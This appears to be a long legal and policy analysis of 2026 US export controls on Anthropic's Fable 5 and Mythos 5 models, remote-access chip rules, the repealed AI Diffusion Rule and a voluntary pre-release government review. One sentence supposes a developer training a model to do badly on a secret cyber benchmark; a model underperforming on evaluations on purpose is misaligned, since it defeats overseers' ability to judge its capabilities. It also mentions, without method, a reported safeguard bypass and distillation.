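Rozenshtein's second theory is that some of the model's answers are exports. The EAR cover equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, so information necessary to develop or use them could count as technology. If a model writes such information for a foreign user, the government can call the reply a written exchange of technology. The government doesn't need to argue about access, because the user plainly receives the answer.

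In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS concluded that foreign customers who run a program on American servers without downloading it receive no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". An AI model that explains how to break into a computer network is a much better example of that possibility than most cloud software available in 2014.

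The theory covers only a small part of what a model produces. Most output, such as a lease summary or a cake recipe, is not technology for conducting cyberattacks. In 2016 BIS added a note to the rules clarifying that information outside the definition of technology isn't subject to the EAR. Technology that is already public is also exempt. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the Amazon finding as previously known. If they were publicly known, repeating them to a foreigner would not be an export, although providing new code to exploit them might be.

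The Harvard Law Review also objects that Lutnick wrote about the two models, not their answers, and never said which controlled items those answers might help someone build. Export controls may not cover answers that the models have not yet generated, because the possibility of receiving one looks like the "potential access" that BIS said was not a release.

To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, the government must also argue that Anthropic's filters cannot reliably keep such answers from foreign users. Rozenshtein describes this as a prophylactic argument, in which the only safe course is to keep those users out. On this theory, the legality of the order depends largely on how serious the Amazon bypass was, which the two sides never settled.

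Mayer Brown similarly reads the order more narrowly, saying BIS was concerned with what these models could produce and was not asserting authority over AI models in general. That reading fits how the dispute ended. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and lifting them would have made little sense if the models were too sensitive for any foreigner to use.

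If dangerous outputs were the real concern, BIS had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know which models were controlled.

### Access as the export

Only the broadest theory, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export of the model, whatever the model writes, would justify the whole order. Lutnick appears to have believed this. In his second letter, of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he said that safeguards now allowed trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". He permitted that access by lifting the licence requirement for exports and transfers to those partners, which suggests that he treated access as export.

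BIS had told companies something different for years. When a company asked about cloud computing, BIS (2009) replied that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider was therefore "not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". In 2026 Anthropic was in effect penalised for being unable to make that inquiry.

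The 2014 opinion is closer to the facts of the Anthropic case, because it involved customers who used the provider's own software and did not just rent its computers. BIS found no export of software, even when foreign government users ran restricted encryption programs. According to Mayer Brown, companies have widely relied on these opinions and a third from 2011, and all three are still on the BIS website.

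The government could reply that each opinion applies only to the facts that a company described to BIS. The 2009 letter warns that different facts may lead to different obligations, and none of the three opinions concerned a system that can write new attack code on request. The warning is fair, but it supports the theory that dangerous answers are exports better than the theory that access is an export, because a more capable program may send its users more dangerous output without sending them the program itself.

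Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that power. The bill is useful but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubts about a power an agency may already hold.

The government might also turn to the rules on passwords, under which a person who uses "access information" to obtain controlled technology can be responsible for a release. BIS defines access information as information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. A Claude customer's API key is a little like a password, but it doesn't give access to the weights.

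#### The argument from distillation

Distillation is probably the best argument for treating access as a release. A rival developer can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek did this to its models. If enough answers allow someone to copy much of what the model can do, the government can argue that giving someone ordinary access to the model amounts to releasing it.

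The Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to software. An engineer can sometimes reverse engineer source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty. The rules still let an American company give object code to a foreigner in the United States without making a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session a release of the model.

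This comparison holds only inside the United States, because the exclusion for object code belongs to the deemed-export definition. A company that sends object code to Canada has exported software, because it has sent an item out of the country. For foreign customers abroad, the better reply to the distillation argument is that Anthropic sends them answers, not the model. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so it might justify limits on suspicious accounts, but not a ban on a Canadian who asks forty questions a day.

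### Had Anthropic already published the model?

The EAR do not apply to published software or technology. BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as unclassified material "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through subscriptions open to anyone. The Harvard Law Review calls this exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic, and Fable 5 was available to the public.

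It seems a weak defence for a closed model, however. Anthropic let the public use Fable 5, but nobody outside the company had the weights to pass on. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the best reply to the access theory, which is that customers never receive the model. The defence is weaker still for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. The exclusion makes much more sense for open-weight models, because the public can pass on their weights.

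### Three users

The theories lead to different results for different people. Suppose a Canadian developer works in Toronto, a French engineer works in Boston on a visa, and another foreigner without a green card works on the weights at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

| User | If the weights are the export | If dangerous answers are the export | If access is the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian developer in Toronto | Not covered | Covered when an answer contains controlled technology or software | Covered whenever she uses the model |
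| French engineer in Boston | Not covered | Covered when an answer contains controlled technology or source code | Covered whenever he uses the model |
| Foreign Anthropic employee | Probably covered | Covered on the same terms as the engineer in Boston | Covered, but the government doesn't need this theory |

If the Canadian developer asks Fable 5 to tidy up a payroll program, she receives neither the weights nor anything useful for a cyberattack, so the government can bar her from doing this only if access itself is an export. If she gets the model to write a working attack on a piece of software, the government has a much better case for barring her, because controlled code or technical information has crossed the border.

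The French engineer's position is slightly stronger because nothing he receives leaves the country, so the government has to show a release of technology or source code. If the model sent him the same attack as a compiled program, with no source code or explanation, the exclusion for object code would seem to protect him, though it would not protect the Canadian. The Harvard Law Review concludes that if using Fable is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

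The employee is the easiest case for the government, since an engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives technology in the ordinary sense. BIS's third cloud opinion also supports this. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that in 2011 BIS did not treat foreign staff who maintain cloud servers as receiving the customer data stored there. Their access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence.

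The order's legal basis was therefore strongest as applied to some of Anthropic's own staff and weakest as applied to ordinary customers, who made up nearly all the foreigners affected. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control of this kind would make it very hard for American developers to hire foreign researchers.

### Other laws the government could have used

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury Department uses it for most sanctions, including some on cloud services, so relying on it avoids much of the argument about what "release" means. But according to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is an even weaker basis than the EAR for an order like this one.

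The Berman Amendment stops the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds. Fable 5's answers are mostly text, so a customer can argue that they qualify for this exemption. But the Harvard Law Review describes the Treasury's version of the exemption as covering materials that already exist, and a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it.

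The essay says the EAR lack this exemption, which is true in general but not of one of the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817 bars the Secretary from controlling technology "described in section 1702(b)", where Congress put the Berman Amendment. By relying on section 4817, Lutnick gave his opponents a way to raise the informational-materials argument even though he had not used IEEPA.

The Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology. That order was meant to deal with foreign products coming into the United States, not American services going out. Officials also have to decide which countries or people are adversaries, and they would have difficulty including every foreigner. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

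The Defense Production Act of 1950 was an even less natural choice. Its best-known power lets the President make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence, which could help the government obtain a model but not stop foreigners from using one. The act also lets the President allocate scarce goods and services, and in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used that power to restrict exports of masks and gloves. A lawyer could cite this as a precedent for keeping a valuable product in the country, but the agency was dealing with a shortage, whereas the complaint about Fable 5 was that the wrong people might use it. Foreign use of a model does not leave less of it for Americans unless the developer runs short of computing power.

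The government may have had a better tool within export-control law. BIS explains that the 2018 act also directs the President to control Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services. A control on activities can cover services even when nothing is exported, as BIS said in its 2009 cloud opinion about help with missiles and chemical or biological weapons. Under such a rule, the department could have forbidden Anthropic to serve Russian military intelligence without proving that a chat session exports a model. But the rule would have given the department no obvious reason to cut off the Canadian developer.

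### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech is the one customer known to have challenged the order in court. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company is based in San Jose, California, and makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, much like the developer in Toronto. The company sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. It also said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case went on.

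MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform". It claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general standards for federal agency decisions. It also argued that the models were informational materials. Legion said it couldn't wait for an ordinary trial because the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and it could never regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

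The most promising claim was probably that the department had exceeded its powers, for the reasons Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review give. The procedural claim faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act. Another problem for Legion would have been that its American employees lost Fable 5 because Anthropic decided to shut everyone out. Its Canadian developers gave it a much more direct complaint against the order itself.

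The court did not rule on these arguments because Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. If he does, a customer who sues will have no ruling from this case to rely on.

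## General export rules for model weights and remote computing

A published rule can settle in advance much of what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic left unclear. Any company can read which items the rule covers, work out whether it needs a licence and prepare before the requirement takes effect. Customers also know that the same rule applies to any other supplier they switch to.

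The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted that phrase in January 2025, when it gave companies about four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide control on advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced the rule. The US government has since concentrated on the computers that run models, through a bill on remote access and a November 2026 rule on foreign data centres.

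### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) aimed to let the weights of the most advanced American models leave the country only under strict security, and to keep the large groups of chips that train such models in countries where theft or diversion is unlikely. BIS singled out the weights because a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while training a new set of weights is much harder. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips or these weights to any country, including allies, with exceptions.

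Model weights had their own entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It did not cover open-weight models.

A developer can estimate its own total quite easily. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. About two of the six go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the sum is:

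6 × 10^12 × 17 × 10^12 = 1.02 × 10^26

A trillion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens would have needed a licence. With 16 trillion tokens, training would have taken 0.96 × 10^26 operations, just under the threshold, and the developer could have sent the model anywhere without a licence. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for any one token. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about a tenth of the threshold number of operations.

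The test was clear but crude, since it measured the effort that went into a model and not what the model could do. It could not have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which run on the same model, or shown whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

#### Three groups of countries

The rule divided the world into three tiers. Export Compliance Daily lists 18 places in the top tier: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries. EU members such as Poland, Portugal and Austria were not included. The bottom tier contained China and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. The middle tier contained everyone else, more than 120 countries according to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

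BIS limited how much computing power could be shipped to the middle group. It measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), and one exception let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,280 chips with a TPP of 21,000 each, the ceiling for the H200 class in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

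BIS was already worried about remote use. According to a summary on JD Supra, some buyers in favoured countries had to promise not to transfer chips outside the group, and renting out access to the chips over the internet counted as a transfer.

#### A foreign cloud and a foreign user

Suppose an American developer wanted a German cloud company to host its closed model in Frankfurt. Copying the weights there would be an export, but the exception for favoured countries would probably have covered it. For a Polish or Brazilian cloud company, the developer would have needed a licence, and the government would have weighed the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the host accepted. Training the model abroad would not necessarily have avoided the licence requirement, because the rule also applied to some weights produced outside the United States with American technology.

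Under the Diffusion Rule, a customer in Warsaw or São Paulo could have kept using a model on a server in Virginia without anyone needing a licence, because she would have received answers and not weights. If the developer could not place a copy nearby, she might have had slower service, or been unable to use the model for records that had to stay in her country. BIS accepted that developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. The rule would thus have affected where a model ran much more than who could use it, whereas Lutnick's letter cut off users.

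### When the Diffusion Rule ended

Some accounts say that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, and others give November 2026. Both dates have some basis.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The rule had formally taken effect in January, but compliance was not required until 15 May, so in practice companies never had to comply with most of its provisions.

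The announcement did not delete anything from the regulations. A copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still refers to the rule's list of favoured countries. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the definition of model weights, the main exceptions and 4E091, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing.

During the eighteen months in between, some exporters wondered whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the licence requirement for chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it had not, because the requirement dated from November 2023 and did not depend on the Diffusion Rule. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that the non-enforcement policy covered only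 the rule's destination controls, and only where no such company was involved.

4E091 was formally still on the control list when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, and it may have covered the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick relied on other provisions. Using 4E091 would have been awkward because BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

With 4E091 gone, the control list no longer has an entry written for model weights. BIS can still try to restrict closed weights by letter. There is no standing licence requirement, but foreign customers also have no published threshold to show which models the government is likely to restrict next.

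### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS's authority over such access would no longer depend on an export.

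Supporters are mainly concerned about chips. A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia processor can rent one in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies seeking to get around controls on physical chips.

The power could extend well beyond chips, though. A closed model's weights on a server in Virginia are presumably subject to the EAR too. When a developer in Toronto sends a prompt to that server, the government could plausibly say she has remote access to the weights, even though she never receives them. The government would then no longer have to show that the model's answer "releases" technology to her, which was the weakest part of its case for the June order.

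Under the bill, BIS would still have to impose a licence requirement, by rule or letter, to cut her off. But of the general measures Washington has considered since 2025, the bill could do the most to strengthen the legal basis for cutting off ordinary users of hosted models.

It would probably also change how providers deal with their customers. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advises companies to expect closer scrutiny of cloud arrangements with foreign users, particularly those with possible ties to China, and to strengthen their customer checks and records. For most foreign customers this would mean extra paperwork. In a future cut-off, a provider that had already checked its customers' identities could cut off only the foreign ones, which Anthropic could not do in June. That would be better for American customers, but it would also remove one reason for the government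 to hesitate before ordering a cut-off.

The bill is not yet law, as far as the public record shows. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that it still needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. The sponsors and cosponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519, are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. BIS acted on remote access in November without waiting for Congress, citing its existing authority under the 2018 act.

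### The November 2026 rule on data centres

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", meaning it applies before BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The text rarely uses the term "artificial intelligence" because an executive order now has agencies write "super intelligence" instead.

The rule has two main parts that matter to foreign customers. The first requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The restriction's main purpose is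 to reach data centres outside those countries that serve their companies, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as applying to data centres inside them.

BIS sets the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 570 chips rated at 21,000 TPP each. It counts data centres that share resources as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays.

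The duty can also arise after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Norway bought them for Norwegian customers and later began supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator would need a licence then. Centres already doing so before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent, if the exporter reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security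 adviser.

#### Does it affect an ordinary customer?

The general export rules do not cover most foreign customers of a hosted American model. The licence requirement still applies to the export or transfer of powerful chips, and remote access matters because it is what someone will use the chips for. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export, which goes slightly further than BIS did.

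The developer in Toronto who uses a model in Virginia is outside the rule because the chips running it stay in the United States. If her provider moved its servers to Canada, the new data centre would need a licence under the first part only if it also supplied enough computing power to companies from the listed countries.

Thailand is one of the five added countries, but the rule does not restrict a Bangkok hospital's use of a model either. If an American company such as Amazon buys the chips for its own data centre in Thailand, the exemption should apply. A Thai cloud company that wants the same chips needs a licence, and a delay or refusal could leave it with less capacity to sell. American clouds might then be the easiest place for the hospital to run any advanced model, which would make it more dependent on the companies that the US government can most easily order to stop serving it.

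The rule is harder to apply to a Chinese-owned company. If its German subsidiary rents thousands of chips in Frankfurt to train a model, the rule clearly applies. If the subsidiary only buys answers from an American model running in Frankfurt, it is unclear whether this counts as "indirect access" to computing power. One could argue that it does, because BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. An office of 40 people would fall far below the threshold, but an app with tens of millions of users might approach it.

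The law firm Wiley Rein similarly concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule "materially narrows" the room left by BIS's older position that remote use of hosted software is not an export, but does not entirely overturn that position. The older position still largely applies to ordinary users of hosted models, so the June letter looks more like an exception than the start of a general policy.

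#### The government's reasons and industry's objections

The government argues that a ban on shipping chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in nearby countries. BIS warns that they could use the computing power to train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold such access to Chinese companies. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule as an "important step".

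The case for acting on remote access is fairly strong, because BIS's cloud opinions had left that gap open. There is less evidence for the rule's exact limits. BIS's general warning about dangerous models does not explain why the rule should cover 570 chips but not 500, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies in the industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds data centres together.

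The firm's more serious objection is that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals that gave Chinese and other listed companies remote access. A company that relied on the old cloud opinions would understandably object if BIS suggested that its deals had been unlawful all along.

The rule also has a commercial cost. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The same firm says that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China, so its figures support both critics and defenders of the rule. Cloud companies in the five added countries are also at a disadvantage, because their American competitors can import chips under an exemption that local companies cannot use. Gayed, who writes for investors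 and favours deregulation, presents this as an advantage of the rule, but the governments of Brazil and Singapore are unlikely to agree.

The administration also made the rule in an unusual way. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Because the rule was published, data centres could read it, had 90 days to seek a licence for existing services and had a chance to object. Anthropic's customers had none of these in June. But companies could not comment before the rule took effect, and they learned its terms only three days earlier, when BIS put it on public display.

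## Government review before a model is released

The export rules apply to existing models and chips, but the US government can also step in before a new model is released. President Trump created a process for this in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Developers take part voluntarily. In the best-documented case, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 for at least twelve days at the White House's request.

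### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary procedure for developers whose models do well on it. A new model would go through the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The developer contacts the government during development to find out whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
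2. Officials assess its advanced cyber capabilities with the classified benchmark.
3. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
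5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get it next.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", though many summaries count them back from its public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves. If officials took the full 30 days and the partners then had six weeks, everyone else would get the model 72 days after the developer handed it over. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft of the order, which Trump abandoned in May, gave officials 90 days.

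Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore skip the review without breaking the order. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden, finds no penalty for skipping it but warns that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner.

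Two of the order's closing provisions make section 3(c) less reassuring. One preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department can still use export controls against a developer that declines the review. Under the other, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept its model for 50 days instead of 30.

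### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this review before the process was ready. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

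Two days later OpenAI announced a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He had already told employees in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and he hoped for a general launch a couple of weeks later. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

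Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the first group of partners. Axios' source spoke of "government-approved partners", while OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI let officials remove names from the list or only gave it to them.

It is also unclear how much the order against Anthropic influenced OpenAI. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic shut off its models. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed. Officials judged the model's capability more than a month before the classified benchmark was due, so they presumably relied on other tests.

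### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over the final text with a larger group of companies, but did not let them photograph or scan it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that by September the companies were essentially relying on memory.

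Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions, and one source summed up the government's message to developers as "you know what I mean". During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewing a nearly finished model gives more useful results, but it is also more likely to delay the release, because the developer has less work left to do while it waits.

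The White House has some reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry American officials. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. These reasons do not explain why the rest of the framework should be secret, such as who can become a trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework by 13 October.

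#### Why open-weight models are exempt

The framework does not cover open-weight models, and it reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. However, officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending it to these models, according to *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

A voluntary review would do little about Chinese developers, who have no reason to seek the US government's approval. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

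The exemption for open-weight models means that the review can delay foreign customers' access to the leading American closed models but not to the Chinese models they could download instead. It also gives American developers an incentive to publish their models' weights, because those planning to do so could skip the review, even though a model becomes harder to control once anyone can copy it.

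### Who chooses the trusted partners

Until the summer of 2026, developers largely chose their own early users. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. On 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models.

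According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, developers would need the government's explicit approval for their partner lists, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House had launched Gold Eagle that week as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409 had called for such a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but gave it no role in deciding who could use a model. Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, which covers the same CNBC report, says only that future launches "could require" approval.

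A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies engage with it voluntarily. This does not fully address the report, which was mainly about who could use a model early, not whether a company could release it. Officials could let OpenAI choose the release date and still exclude a bank in Singapore from the first group of users.

#### Can a foreign company qualify?

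No public rule says whether foreign companies can be trusted partners. The order says trusted partners should help protect "critical infrastructure" but doesn't specify whose. It also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but gives no foreign examples.

In the spring, the administration's list of organisations approved for an earlier Mythos model included many from overseas. But when Lutnick partly lifted the June controls, his list covered only American companies and federal agencies. A French utility that runs water plants in New Jersey might therefore have a better chance of approval than one that operates only in France, but this is a guess.

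It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the White House had asked for US review to come before tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

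The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported in September that many American companies wanted to become trusted partners, but that nobody outside the administration knew how the programme worked. These companies can lobby officials in Washington, but a foreign customer, such as a hospital in Lisbon, may not know whom to ask.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

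Under a licensing system, a company may not act until an official gives permission. Executive Order 14409 does not require permission, so it does not create a licence in the strict legal sense.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system for AI models. Officials set the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets early access and influence when the public can have it. The think tank accepts that no single step is a licence, but argues that together they have the same effect. It also sees the June order as an implicit threat to every other developer, because the order came less than two weeks after the President had disclaimed any licensing power.

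Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. She calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request before release. The closest comparison is Anthropic, which received the June export-control letter within hours of missing officials' deadline.

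That comparison makes the think tank's case fairly convincing for the few companies with leading closed models. The case is weaker for the rest of the industry, because many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. The GPT-5.6 delay was also short, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with officials. One release is not much evidence of how the government would act if a developer and the NSA seriously disagreed.

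If this is a licence, it also lacks the usual protections. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, and applicants can usually get a written decision and appeal against it. The think tank worries that a president could use the informal version to favour a friendly company, or to give one political party a new model before an election. It does not claim that either has happened. It also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

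The law professor J. Benton Heath made a similar criticism in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) on 8 June, before the Anthropic shutdown. He argued that the executive order rests on broad presidential discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June relied on a different legal power, but it fitted that description well.

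### Does the delay help China?

David Sacks, who had defended the government's action against Anthropic on 13 June, objected when officials asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. He wrote that Trump had rightly chosen a pro-innovation strategy for the AI race a year earlier and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race", because other countries would not slow down to match American restrictions, according to The Next Web.

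Sacks is right that the framework slows American closed models but not Chinese models. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, so some customers already had a realistic alternative. A twelve-day delay would help a Chinese competitor very little, but an American developer could lose many of its foreign customers if only trusted partners had its model for several months.

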